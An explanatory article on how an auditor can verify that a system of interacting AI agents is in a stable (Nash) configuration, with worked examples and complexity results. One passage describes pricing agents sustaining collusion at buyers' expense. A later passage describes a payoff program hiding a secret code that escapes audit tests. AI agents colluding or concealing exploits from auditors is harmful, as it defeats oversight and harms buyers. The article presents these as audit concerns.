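# Verifying That a System of Many AI Agents Is in a Stable Configuration

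## What a stable configuration is and what an auditor must show

A group of AI agents is in a stable configuration when no agent could do better for itself by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs the same. Game theorists also call this self-enforcing, because it holds without any outside authority. The agents might be pricing programs on a marketplace, trading bots, or assistants built on language models that compete for the same delivery slots. An auditor is anyone who has to establish that a particular deployed system is stable, such as a regulator or the operator of the platform the agents use.

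Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although these systems will soon interact, and that groups of advanced agents already trade million-dollar assets. Testing agents one at a time cannot show whether a configuration is stable, because what benefits one agent depends on what the others are doing.

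### Policies, payoffs and deviation gains

A policy is an agent's complete rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. For a one-off choice, the policy is a single action or a set of probabilities for picking among several. A profile, or configuration, consists of one policy for each agent. A payoff is a number that scores the result for one agent, such as its profit or the negative of its delay.

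Write π for a profile of n policies, πᵢ for the policy of agent i, and π₋ᵢ for the policies of everybody else. Let uᵢ(π) be the payoff that agent i can expect under π. The agent's deviation gain is the most it could add to that payoff by switching policy while the others keep theirs:

gᵢ(π) = max over πᵢ′ of [ uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ]

The gain is never below zero, because an agent can always stay as it is. A profile is a Nash equilibrium when every agent's deviation gain is zero, so that each agent's policy is a best response to the others. Spelled out, the following inequality has to hold for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′:

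uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

The condition fails if any agent has a profitable alternative. Adding a tolerance ε to the right-hand side gives the condition for an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε.

The tolerance is useful in practice because payoffs are measured with some error and an agent may not bother to switch for a trivial gain. It also helps because a computer that stores probabilities as fractions cannot always represent an exact equilibrium. Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2009), in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, recall that some three-player games with rational payoffs have no equilibrium in which all the probabilities are rational numbers. They scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 before they use ε. An auditor who reports "stable to within 0.05" should also state the payoff scale, because the tolerance means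 little without it.

The smallest example is the game of pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because the loser would always do better by showing the other side. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal probability. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, each player's probabilities are within 2ε of one half, so in this game, if neither player can gain much by deviating, both must be playing close to the equilibrium.

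### Ten agents and two servers

Suppose ten agents each send a job to one of two servers. The delay on server A equals the number of agents using it, and the delay on server B is always 6. Each agent tries only to minimize its own delay.

With six agents on A and four on B, every agent waits 6. An agent that moves from A to B still waits 6, and an agent that moves from B to A becomes the seventh user there and waits 7. No agent gains by moving, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. Five agents on each server is also an equilibrium, because the agents on A wait 5 and would wait longer on B, while an agent that moves from B to A becomes the sixth user there and still waits 6.

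With k agents on A, the total delay is k² + 6(10 − k) = (k − 3)² + 51, which is lowest when three agents use A.

| Agents on A | Total delay | Gain from moving A to B | Gain from moving B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | −3 | 2 |
| 4 | 52 | −2 | 1 |
| 5 | 55 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | 67 | 1 | −2 |
| 8 | 76 | 2 | −3 |

The best arrangement is not stable, because an agent on B could cut its delay from 6 to 4 by moving to A. Loosening the tolerance does not help distinguish good arrangements from bad ones. At ε = 2, the arrangement with three agents on A passes, but so does the one with eight, whose total delay is 1.5 times as large.

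If the agents move one at a time, and only when they gain, they end up at an equilibrium. *Selfish Rounting and Price of Anarchy* (Feige, 2024) gives the general argument, which uses a potential function, a single number that every improving move lowers. For the servers it is (1 + 2 + … + k) + 6(10 − k). When an agent switches, this number changes by exactly as much as the agent's own delay. Starting from three agents on A, it falls from 48 to 46 to 45 and can fall no further. Five agents are then on A, and total delay has risen from 51 to 55, even though each agent that moved reduced its own delay at the time.

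This example has many stable profiles. Of the 1,024 ways to assign ten named agents to two servers, 462 put five or six agents on A, and all of these are equilibria. Random policies add more equilibria. If every agent picks A with probability 5/9, an agent on A shares it with five others on average and has an expected delay of 6, the same as on B, so nobody gains by switching.

### Stable and desirable

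Economists and computer scientists measure the gap between equilibrium and optimum with two ratios. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. For the servers these are 60/51, about 1.18, and 55/51, about 1.08. Feige gives a smaller game of the same type, in which two drivers choose between a road with a constant cost of 2 and a road whose cost equals the number of drivers on it. The game is in equilibrium when both drivers take the second road, for a total cost of 4, and also when they take different roads, for a total cost of 3.

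The gap can be much larger. Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, describes a four-player network in which it is an equilibrium for everyone to take the direct route, at a total cost of 4, and also for everyone to take the detour, at a total cost of 10. When the cost of a road rises steeply enough with traffic, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. The chapter also covers Braess's paradox, in which adding a free road to a network raises every driver's cost at equilibrium from 1.5 to 2. Traffic is in equilibrium both before and after the road opens, so an auditor who reported only on stability would record no change.

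Competition authorities worry about price collusion, which can be stable. If each seller's pricing agent would answer a price cut with a long price war, no agent gains by cutting, and high prices can be a Nash equilibrium at the buyers' expense. Hammond and colleagues count collusion, miscoordination and conflict among the main ways in which systems of many agents fail. Collusion is a failure even though the agents cooperate well. Evidence that it is stable is, if anything, bad news, because it suggests that the collusion will not end by itself.

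An audit needs separate entries for whether a configuration is stable and whether it is desirable. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026), a study of language-model agents, keeps the two apart. It first measures whether the agents' joint action is a Nash equilibrium and, if so, records which equilibrium they reached, such as the one labelled "Green Transition" or "Tragedy of the Commons". The paper treats Nash equilibrium as a diagnostic of whether behaviour fits the incentives, and explicitly not of whether the behaviour is optimal or desirable.

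An operator who dislikes a stable outcome can change the payoffs. Roughgarden proves, for networks with very many small users and suitably smooth costs, that if each user faced its own delay plus the delay it adds for others, the equilibrium would match the optimum. For the ten agents, a similar solution is to add a charge equivalent to 2.5 units of delay for using server A. This makes three agents on A the only equilibrium in fixed actions, because each of the three then bears 5.5, compared with 6 on B, and a fourth user of A would bear 6.5.

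### Other kinds of equilibrium

Nash equilibrium applies to agents that choose separately. When a shared signal coordinates them, the corresponding concept is correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint actions in which no agent, once told its own action, expects to gain by taking a different one. For example, a dispatcher produces a correlated equilibrium by picking five agents at random each morning and sending them to A. Every agent then waits 5.5 on average.

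A subgame-perfect equilibrium remains an equilibrium from every point the interaction could reach, including points it never reaches in practice. This excludes arrangements that rely on a threat an agent would be worse off carrying out.

In a strong equilibrium, no group of agents can change their strategies together so that every member gains. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) does not cover such groups because it assumes that participants act independently and do not communicate. This assumption needs checking for AI agents that exchange messages.

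### Checking, finding, and proving something about all equilibria

An auditor may face any of several tasks that sound alike and differ a great deal in difficulty.

The auditor is given a profile and must decide whether it is an equilibrium, a problem Schoenebeck and Vadhan call IsNash. Suppose there are n agents with m actions each, every agent plays a fixed action, and a table lists the payoffs for every combination of actions. For each agent, the auditor compares its current payoff with the payoff from each of its m − 1 other actions, holding the other agents' actions fixed. That makes n(m − 1) comparisons. The auditor does not need to check random mixtures of actions, because a mixture's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs of the actions in it and so cannot exceed the largest of them.

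For the ten agents and two servers this comes to ten comparisons. Since the agents are interchangeable, two would do.

The payoff table grows much faster than the number of comparisons. Schoenebeck and Vadhan note that with two actions per agent, the table has n · 2ⁿ entries. Going from ten agents to sixty raises the number of comparisons from ten to sixty, but the number of entries from 10,240 to about 7 × 10¹⁹. No one writes out a table that large, so real systems come with a shorter description, such as a program that computes payoffs from actions, or a network in which each agent's payoff depends only on its neighbours. The rule for the two servers, for example, takes two sentences. But a short description can make it hard to work out what payoff an agent should expect when the others act at random, and then even checking whether a configuration is stable takes a lot of computation.

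Letting policies react to events also multiplies the alternatives. An agent that can distinguish 20 situations and has two actions in each has 2²⁰ deterministic policies, more than a million, and the m in n(m − 1) must be the number of policies.

Finding an equilibrium means working from the game alone. Nash proved that one always exists when the agents and their actions are finite in number and random choice is allowed, but his proof does not give an easy way to compute it. If each agent must pick a fixed action, there may be no equilibrium. Roughgarden gives an example of a network with two players, one routing twice as much traffic as the other, in which at least one player would gain by switching whatever routes they choose. A designer who wants to recommend a configuration has to find an equilibrium, but an auditor of a running system usually does not, since the system already supplies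 a profile to check.

An auditor who does not know which equilibrium the agents will settle into, for example before launch, needs to prove that a property holds in all of them. Computer scientists study this problem as part of rational verification, which means checking whether a property holds in some or all equilibria of a formally specified system of agents. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) distinguishes three questions: whether some equilibrium satisfies a given specification (E-Nash), whether all equilibria do (A-Nash), and whether any equilibrium exists (Non-emptiness).

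In the server example, total delay is at most 55 in some equilibria but not in others. It is at most 60 in every equilibrium, and proving this does not require listing them. Any agent can secure a delay of 6 by going to B, so no agent at equilibrium expects to wait longer than that, and the expected total for ten agents is at most 60. A result of this form is powerful, but it covers only systems that are in equilibrium. If eight agents use A out of habit, the system is not in equilibrium, and its total delay of 76 does not contradict the bound.

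An auditor can also check a set of profiles, a middle case between a single profile and all equilibria. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) treats checking as a decision problem of its own, in which the input includes a finite description of a possibly infinite set of profiles. This suits an auditor who knows the general form of the agents' policies but not every detail.

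### What the audit has to get right

Whichever task the auditor takes on, the answer is only as good as three inputs.

The auditor first needs to specify the agents' payoffs, because changing them can change the verdict even when the servers and the observed choices stay the same. Suppose one company owns all ten agents and has built each of them to minimise the company's total delay. The profile with five agents on each server is then no longer an equilibrium, because an agent can reduce the total from 55 to 52 by moving from A to B. The only stable split is now three on A and seven on B. With AI agents, it is often unclear which payoffs to use. They could be based on the reward used in training, the instructions in the prompt or the profit of the firm that deploys the agent, and these may differ.

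An auditor must also establish which policies the agents are running, because the actions seen so far don't determine them. Suppose the five-and-five profile repeats every day. In one version of the system, the agents on A always choose A. In another, they choose A until the delay there exceeds 5, then switch to B permanently. The two systems produce identical records as long as nobody moves. If one agent on B tries A in the first system, it waits 6 and gains nothing. In the second, it waits 6 for one day, the five others leave, and it waits 1 from then on. The first system is in equilibrium and the second is not. The definition of equilibrium holds the other agents' policies fixed, including their reactions, and the record doesn't show reactions that have never occurred.

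Finally, the auditor has to know which deviations are available. If there is a third server with a delay of 4 that the auditor overlooked, both equilibria in the table disappear. Agents that write code, open accounts or message one another can have deviations that no one listed, including some that involve several agents moving together.

### Three levels of access

How much of this an auditor can pin down depends on what the operator hands over.

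An auditor with a full specification has the rules of the environment, the payoffs and the policies in explicit form. The auditor can then determine, by calculation or proof, how much an agent could gain by deviating, and the result can cover every policy the specification allows, including those no one has tried. The result applies to the deployed system to the extent that the specification matches it. A language model's weights determine its policy, but in a form far too large for current methods of proof, so an auditor who has the weights mostly works by running the model.

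With a simulator, or with agents that the auditor can query, the auditor can replace one agent's policy, run the system again and compare payoffs. If the substitute policy earns the agent 2 more, apart from sampling error, then 2 is a lower bound on that agent's deviation gain, and the profile is not stable at any tolerance below 2. If the search finds no improvement, the gain may be zero or the search may have missed a better policy. In the server game the auditor can easily tell which is true, because each agent has only one alternative action and ten trials cover every alternative. For policies in a long interaction, the auditor also needs an argument about the policies that remain untried.

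An auditor who has only logs can see what the agents did and perhaps what they earned, but not what would have happened if they had acted differently. Suppose the logs cover a year in which exactly five agents used each server every day, with a delay of 5 on A and 6 on B. The auditor cannot tell from these logs what the delay on A would be with six agents. The system is stable if that delay is 6, but if it is 5.5, every agent on B has a deviation gain of 0.5. The auditor has to get the missing number from a model of the server or from days when the agents happened to vary their choices. Statistical tests for collusion have the same problem.

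### Complexity classes

Researchers describe how hard these tasks are using terms from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. The account below, except for the entry on #P, follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*.

- P contains the problems that a computer can decide in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input size, such as n² or n³. Theorists conventionally treat these as feasible.
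- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Whether some setting of true and false satisfies a logical formula is the standard example: the setting itself is the certificate.
- coNP is the mirror image, with short certificates for "no". Whether a formula is true under all settings belongs here, since one failing setting refutes it. A profitable deviation plays the same role for a claim of equilibrium, provided that payoffs are quick to compute.
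- #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains counting problems: how many settings satisfy the formula, where NP is concerned only with whether there is one. Such counts come up when many agents randomise, because the probability of an outcome depends on how many combinations of choices lead to it.
- PSPACE contains everything a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Typical members involve alternating moves, such as whether one side can force a win in a version of Go with a bounded number of rounds.
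- EXPTIME, which the encyclopedia writes as EXP, allows a number of steps that grows exponentially. The question of whether White can force a win in chess on an n × n board is in this class.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it efficiently. It is complete if it also belongs to the class, which makes it one of the most difficult problems in that class.

P lies inside both NP and coNP, these lie inside PSPACE, and PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME. Mathematicians have proved that P and EXPTIME differ, so an EXPTIME-complete problem has no polynomial-time method. No one has proved the same for NP-complete, coNP-complete or PSPACE-complete problems, but nearly all specialists believe it. So if a checking problem is coNP-complete, no known method avoids exponential growth on every input, and few expect to find one. This growth is a problem even with a modest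 number of agents. Sixty agents with two actions each have 2⁶⁰ joint actions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a 60-digit binary number can exceed the age of the universe in seconds.

All these classifications concern the worst case over all inputs of a given size. A particular system can be far easier than its class suggests. In the server game, for example, the auditor would still need only two comparisons if there were sixty agents instead of ten.

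## How hard it is to check a proposed equilibrium

Checking a profile can become hard when a short program replaces the payoff table, partly because an agent can have too many alternative actions to try. An agent that submits a 100-bit message has 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions, about 10³⁰. Even if the payoff program scored a billion messages per second, trying them all would take about 40 trillion years.

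Random choice causes trouble of its own. If the agents randomise independently, agent i's expected payoff is a sum over all joint actions s = (s₁, …, sₙ), with each payoff weighted by its probability:

uᵢ(π) = Σₛ uᵢ(s) · π₁(s₁) · π₂(s₂) · … · πₙ(sₙ)

Here πⱼ(sⱼ) is the probability that agent j picks action sⱼ. When sixty agents each choose between two actions by tossing a coin, the sum has 2⁶⁰ terms, so comparing even two actions for one agent takes a huge amount of computation.

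Sometimes there is a shortcut. In the two-server example, the expected delay for an agent on A is 1 plus the sum of the other agents' probabilities of choosing A, which takes 59 additions for sixty agents. The complexity results below address whether every payoff program an auditor might encounter has such a shortcut.

### Circuit games and graph games

Schoenebeck and Vadhan study two compact ways of describing a large game. In a circuit game, a network of logic gates computes the payoffs from the agents' actions, which are encoded as bits. Circuit games can describe essentially any system whose payoffs a computer can quickly compute from the actions. In a graph game, each agent's payoff depends only on the actions of its neighbours in a given network, and each agent has its own small table of payoffs.

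Suppose there are sixty agents with two actions each, and each agent's payoff depends on its own action and those of three neighbours. Each agent's payoff table has 2⁴ = 16 entries, so the whole game has 960. A single table listing every agent's payoff for every joint action would have about 7 × 10¹⁹. If every agent affects every other, separate tables are no smaller in total, because each one has to cover all the joint actions.

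IsNash, the problem of checking a given profile, also takes a tolerance ε as input. The correct answer is "yes" if the profile is a Nash equilibrium and "no" if some agent's deviation gain exceeds ε. If the largest gain lies between zero and ε, either answer is acceptable. This allows methods that estimate payoffs instead of calculating them exactly.

The difficulty of checking an equilibrium depends heavily on how small ε may be. Writing down ε = 1/2¹⁰⁰ takes only about a hundred binary digits, so a method that has to run in polynomial time cannot take 2¹⁰⁰ steps to reach that precision. Schoenebeck and Vadhan call this case exponentially small error. With polynomially small error, the number of steps may be polynomial in 1/ε, so a method could take a million steps when ε is 1/1,000. With constant error, ε stays the same however large the game is.

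| Game | ε zero or exponentially small | ε polynomially small or constant | Every agent plays a fixed action, any ε below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph game | in P | in P | in P |
| Circuit game, two agents, many actions | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Circuit game, many agents, two actions each | P^#P-complete | BPP-complete | P-complete |
| Circuit game, many agents, many actions | coNP^#P-complete | coNP^BPP-complete | coNP-complete |

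BPP is the class of problems that a computer can decide in polynomial time using random numbers, while erring at most a third of the time. Repeating the run and taking a majority vote makes errors as rare as the user likes, so theorists regard these problems as feasible to solve.

A superscript names the class of problems whose answers the computer gets instantly, so P^#P contains whatever a computer could decide in polynomial time given answers to the counting questions in #P. In coNP^#P, a false claim of equilibrium has a short refutation, which is an agent and a better action for it, but checking that the action is better requires those counts. In coNP^BPP, random sampling is enough to check this.

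The first row is favourable for auditors because the number of inequalities to check in a graph game is polynomial, and each expected payoff is a sum over the neighbours' actions only. For the sixty agents above, the auditor evaluates two actions per agent against eight combinations of neighbours' actions, a total of 960 terms.

### Turning a formula into a game

Theorists prove that a problem is hard by showing that a fast method for it would also solve a problem they already believe to be hard. For circuit games with many actions, the proof uses a game with one active agent. The agent can either accept a payoff of 0 or assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula, which pays 1 if the assignment makes the formula true and 0 otherwise. The profile to check is the one in which the agent accepts 0.

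That profile is an equilibrium exactly when no setting satisfies the formula. A fast general method for checking equilibria would therefore also decide satisfiability. Allowing a tolerance ε below 1 does not make the problem easier, because the deviation gain is always 0 or 1.

When each agent has only two actions, there are few deviations to try, so the difficulty has to come from randomness. Schoenebeck and Vadhan turn a formula with n variables into a game with n + 1 agents. If n = 60, sixty of the agents play matching pennies in pairs, so in equilibrium each tosses a fair coin. Their tosses also set the formula's variables. The remaining agent chooses between a safe action with a payoff of ½ and a risky one with a payoff of 1 if the tosses satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise.

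In the profile to check, this agent always takes the risk. If m of the 2⁶⁰ settings satisfy the formula, the agent's expected payoff is m/2⁶⁰. The safe action gives 1/2, so the auditor has to determine whether m is at least 2⁵⁹, which is exactly when the profile is an equilibrium. If m is one less than that, the agent could switch to the safe action and gain 1/2⁶⁰, less than 10⁻¹⁸ on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

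Checking a proposed equilibrium is hard even when the payoffs are simple. Ianovski (2016), in *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games*, considered games in which each player controls some true-or-false variables and wins if its own formula is true and loses otherwise. IsNash is still coNP^#P-hard for these games when the number of players is unlimited. Schoenebeck and Vadhan note that the problem is also as hard as the general case when only one agent has an unrestricted number of actions and every other agent has two.

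### Allowing an error

Few operators would care about a gain of 10⁻¹⁸. If the auditor accepts a tolerance such as 0.01, the complexity of checking a proposed equilibrium among many agents with two actions each falls from P^#P to BPP, because the auditor can estimate the enormous sum by sampling instead of computing it exactly.

The auditor draws a joint action at random from the profile and runs the payoff program on it, then changes only one agent's action and runs the program again. The difference between the two payoffs lies between −1 and 1, and its average over many draws approaches the true gain or loss from the change. The number of draws needed depends on the precision wanted and hardly at all on the number of joint actions. Schoenebeck and Vadhan show that a number of draws polynomial in 1/ε brings the chance of any mistake among the 2n comparisons below one third.

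Showing that a system is stable to within 0.01 is therefore far easier for an auditor than showing that it is exactly stable. But if payoffs range over a million dollars per round, an agent could still gain up to $10,000 each round by deviating. The method also requires a payoff program or simulator, so an auditor who has only logs cannot use it.

Sampling does not reduce the number of actions an auditor must check. Suppose that only one of an agent's 2¹⁰⁰ possible messages earns it more than its current one. The auditor can accurately estimate the payoff of any message, but testing a billion messages at random would find the profitable one with probability below 10⁻²⁰. This is why circuit games with many actions remain hard at every tolerance below 1.

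If a competitor or a former employee names the profitable message, the auditor can confirm the claim with a modest number of samples. But the auditor learns little about whether such a message exists if nobody comes forward.

### Agents that interact over time

The games so far last a single round, but deployed agents usually act repeatedly, remember what happened and react to it. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026) works out how hard it is to check a profile in that setting.

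The environment has a finite set of states. In each state, a limited number of agents choose actions, and their choices determine the probability of moving to each next state. This limit keeps the description of the environment short. If all k agents could act at once with two actions each, the table of transition probabilities might need 2ᵏ entries for every pair of states, and an auditor would learn little from a result about time "exponential in the size of the input".

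Each agent has a reachability goal, which is to visit at least one state in a given set. Its payoff is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so its expected payoff is its probability of success. Rajasekaran and Vardi chose these simple goals because richer ones, written in temporal logic, can be so hard to evaluate that they obscure how hard it is to check the equilibrium itself.

A policy is a machine with a finite number of memory states. Each time it observes the environment, it updates its memory by a fixed rule and then gives a probability for each available action. The interaction ends after a set number of steps, called the horizon. The horizon is written in binary in the input, so forty digits are enough to specify a trillion steps.

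To predict what happens next, the auditor needs to know the situation, which is the combination of the environment's state, every agent's memory state and the time. Twenty agents with four memory states each have 4²⁰ joint memory states, about a trillion. With 100 environment states and 1,000 steps, there are about 10¹⁷ situations, although the policies and the rules might fit on a few pages.

Rajasekaran and Vardi prove that checking whether a profile is a Nash equilibrium in this model is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists for the general problem. They also prove that checking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium is in PSPACE. It is surprising that the second check appears easier, because every subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that must also meet many other conditions.

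### Why the stricter condition is easier to check

A small example shows why. An agent first chooses between a lottery, which succeeds with probability 0.75, and a corridor with three doors in a row. At each door it can pull the left handle, which ends the game in failure, or the right handle, which opens the door. If it gets through all three doors, it succeeds with probability q.

Under the proposed policy, the agent enters the lottery. If it were ever in the corridor, it would pull the left handle at every door.

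Suppose first that q = 1. The agent could raise its chance of success from 0.75 to 1 by entering the corridor and pulling the right-hand handle at all three doors, so the profile is not a Nash equilibrium. The gain requires all four changes together. If the agent changes only what it does at the doors, it never reaches them and its chance stays at 0.75. If it enters the corridor but pulls even one left-hand handle, it is certain to fail.

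Now suppose q = 0.5. The best the agent can do in the corridor is worse than the lottery, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium.

In both cases, the third door alone is enough to show that the policy is not subgame-perfect. An agent at that door succeeds with probability 0 if it pulls the left handle and q if it pulls the right. The checker can stop once it finds one such mistake. To decide whether the profile is a Nash equilibrium, however, it has to calculate the combined value of all the possible corrections, measured from the start.

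Rajasekaran and Vardi show that if a profile is not subgame-perfect, then in some situation that the interaction could reach, one agent can improve its chance of success from there by changing only its action in that situation. We can see why by working backwards from the last step, where no choice remains that could affect the outcome, to the first situation in which the agent's policy does less well than it could. Everything the policy does after that point is already the best possible, so the loss must come from the action it takes there, and replacing that action is an improvement. Game theorists call this result the one-shot deviation principle.

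The PSPACE method searches for such a mistake in four stages:

1. It picks an agent, a situation and an alternative action.
2. It confirms that some sequence of possible moves leads to the situation. It builds this sequence one step at a time and keeps only the current situation and the next one in memory.
3. It computes the agent's chance of success from there, once under the proposed policy and once with the single change.
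4. It compares the two probabilities digit by digit, starting with the most significant. If the change gives the larger number, the profile is not subgame-perfect.

If this choice reveals no mistake, the method tries another and reuses the same memory. There are exponentially many situations, but each takes little space to write down. The two probabilities can have exponentially many digits, so the method never stores either one in full. It computes each digit as needed, using techniques for solving large systems of equations in parallel.

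To check a Nash equilibrium, the checker holds the other agents' policies fixed, so the remaining agent faces a Markov decision process, the standard model of one decision-maker in an environment with chance events. The checker computes the agent's chance of success under the proposed policy. It then works backwards from the last step through every situation to find the best achievable chance, and compares the two at the starting point. This can take exponential time because there can be exponentially many situations.

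Rajasekaran and Vardi prove that no essentially faster method works in general. They build a game around an abstract computer with n memory cells. Each of n agents stores the contents of one cell, and together their policies carry out the computation. One further agent can either take a fixed chance of success or start the computation and steer it. Under the proposed policies, it takes the fixed chance. If the computer can reach an accepting result, the agent gains by deviating, because it can steer the computer there and succeed for certain. Otherwise, the fixed chance is better. A fast checker could therefore determine whether the computer can reach an accepting result, a problem already proved to be as hard as any in EXPTIME.

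This construction does not show that approximate checks are hard, because the possible gain from deviating is tiny. With a horizon of F steps, the fixed chance of success is 1 − 0.25^(F−1), so the agent can gain at most 0.25^(F−1) by deviating. That is below 0.00001 at ten steps, and the horizons in the proof are exponentially long, so every profile in the construction would pass an audit at any realistic tolerance. Some such systems are still hard to check even with a tolerance. The other agents' memories can also hold the variables of a formula, which the deviating agent sets one by one, and its payoff rises from 0 to 1 if the formula comes out true. The auditor then has to search for a satisfying setting again.

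The PSPACE method may still take exponential time. The stricter concept is easier only if PSPACE and EXPTIME differ, which no one has proved.

The result suggests that an auditor who has the policies in explicit form should run the subgame-perfect test first. A profile that passes is also a Nash equilibrium, so the auditor needs no further check. If the profile fails, the auditor has a specific situation and a better action to examine, but still has to find out whether the mistake affects what the agent can gain from the start. The mistake has no such effect in the corridor with q = 0.5.

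### Finding an equilibrium

For a two-player game in table form, checking a proposed equilibrium takes a few sums per action. Finding an equilibrium is thought to be harder, and theorists classify its difficulty using a complexity class called PPAD.

The defining problem of PPAD is End-of-the-Line. It involves a network of 2ⁿ points, each with at most one successor and one predecessor. Two short programs compute the successor and predecessor of any point. The solver knows one point where a line begins and has to find another point where a line begins or ends. Such a point must exist, because the line cannot go on forever in a finite network. But following the line may take exponentially many steps, and no one knows a shortcut that always works.

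Finding an equilibrium is also a search for something guaranteed to exist, since Nash's theorem shows that every finite game has an equilibrium. Schoenebeck and Vadhan recount how quickly researchers classified the problem's complexity. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. Others extended this to three players, and Chen and Deng then proved it for two. Chen, Deng and Teng showed that the problem remains hard even when a polynomially small error is allowed. Two-player games are much easier when a constant error is allowed, because a known method then takes only slightly more than polynomial time.

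*Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (Rubinstein, 2018) proves that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even for a constant ε, when there are many players and a circuit computes the payoffs. The proof uses a slightly stricter definition of equilibrium, in which every action that a player sometimes takes must be within ε of the best. It covers a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ and 10,000 actions per player, so on its own it does not settle whether the problem is hard at the tolerances an auditor would normally use.

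Every game in Rubinstein's proof has an equilibrium in which each player takes a fixed action. Finding that equilibrium is hard, but if someone supplied it, an auditor could easily confirm it by trying each player's 9,999 alternative actions.

If no efficient method finds equilibria in general, then no efficient training process does either, so an auditor has reason to check the profile itself even if the operator argues that the agents have trained long enough to reach an equilibrium. The operator's argument is more plausible in some structured games. For example, a polynomial-time method finds an approximate equilibrium in a graph game whose network is a tree and whose agents each have two actions.

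In Rajasekaran and Vardi's model, checking whether a given profile is a Nash equilibrium takes, in the worst case, about as much work as finding one. Working backwards from the last step takes exponential time and produces a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is always a Nash equilibrium.

### Asking whether a good or bad equilibrium exists

Before a marketplace launches, a regulator might want to know whether it has any equilibrium in which buyers do well. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) proved that such questions are NP-hard, even when the game has only two players with identical roles and every payoff is listed.

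Much of what a regulator might ask about a game's equilibria is hard to compute. It is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium with at least a given total payoff, one that gives a particular player at least a given amount, or one in which a player uses a particular action. It is also NP-hard to decide whether there is more than one equilibrium. Counting the equilibria is #P-hard.

All these results come from one construction. It starts with a formula in n variables, written as a list of clauses. A clause holds if at least one of its literals is true, where a literal is a variable or its negation. Each of the two players can name a literal, a variable or a clause, or choose a default action. Both players choosing the default is always an equilibrium, with a payoff of 0 for each.

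If some setting satisfies the formula, there is also an equilibrium in which both players choose at random among the n literals that are true under that setting, and each expects a payoff of 1. The clause actions ensure that the setting satisfies the formula. Naming a clause gives a payoff of 2 if the other player's literal is not in it and 2 − n if it is. If the setting makes the clause true, the other player sometimes names a literal in it, so naming the clause gives at most 1 on average and a player gains nothing by switching to it. If the setting makes the clause false, the other player never names a literal in it, so switching to the clause gives 2 and breaks the equilibrium. The variable actions similarly stop a player from leaving out a variable.

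A game built like this therefore has an equilibrium better than the default exactly when its formula can be satisfied. An auditor who is given a better equilibrium can check it quickly, but deciding whether one exists requires solving the satisfiability problem. The complementary problem, proving that no equilibrium reaches a given total payoff, is coNP-hard.

These questions become even harder when games are described more compactly. For the two-player Boolean games that Ianovski studied, deciding whether some equilibrium meets a payoff requirement is NEXP-complete. NEXP is like NP, except that the certificate and the time to check it may be exponentially long. In some models, no algorithm can decide them. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) shows this for a type of equilibrium in which agents care about risk as well as their average payoff, even in games whose payoffs depend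 only on where play ends.

### What worst-case hardness means for an audit

Given worst-case results of this kind, a regulator should not expect a universal tool that can quickly and correctly check any set of policies against any payoff program. The results do not settle whether a quick check exists for one particular marketplace with known rules. The bound on total delay in the server example took two lines to prove, although proving such bounds is hard in general.

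The auditor can look for several kinds of structure that make checking easier. The clearest is sparse interaction, which puts checking a one-round game in P. Interchangeable agents also help, because if an agent's payoff depends only on how many others choose each server, the auditor needs the probability of each possible count rather than of each joint action. Computing these probabilities by adding one agent at a time takes a few thousand steps for sixty agents, even if delay depends irregularly on the count.

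Checking an equilibrium among agents that act over time can be feasible when their memories are small and the horizon is short. With five agents instead of twenty, and again four memory states each, 100 environment states and 1,000 steps, there are about 100 million situations. An ordinary computer can work backwards through all of them to find each agent's deviation gain.

Before deployment, an operator can limit which agents may affect each other's payoffs or cap the memory that a policy carries from one round to the next. An agent with less memory may do its job less well, but these limits can make an otherwise impossible equilibrium check routine.

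The assumed structure also has to match how the agents actually affect one another. Suppose the auditor treats sixty agents as a sparse network, but all of them draw on the same computing budget. Each agent then affects every other through the budget, so the auditor ends up checking a different game from the one they are playing. Language-model agents are harder still to check because their memory may consist of thousands of words of text, and even two of them can have far too many possible combinations of memories to enumerate.

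An auditor who suspects deliberate concealment has to take the worst case seriously. Worst-case games are artificial for systems whose designers have nothing to hide, since nobody designs a marketplace to encode a logical formula. But a seller that writes part of the payoff program could add a rule that grants a large discount to any agent that submits a secret 100-bit code. The system would look stable in every test that did not include the code, and an agent that knew it could gain a great deal. If the program stores only a scrambled form of the code, as websites do with passwords, reading the program may not reveal the code either.

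When a full check is infeasible, the auditor can still make the narrower claim that no deviation in a stated set gains an agent more than ε. The value of that claim depends on which deviations the set contains.

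## Which deviations an audit must consider

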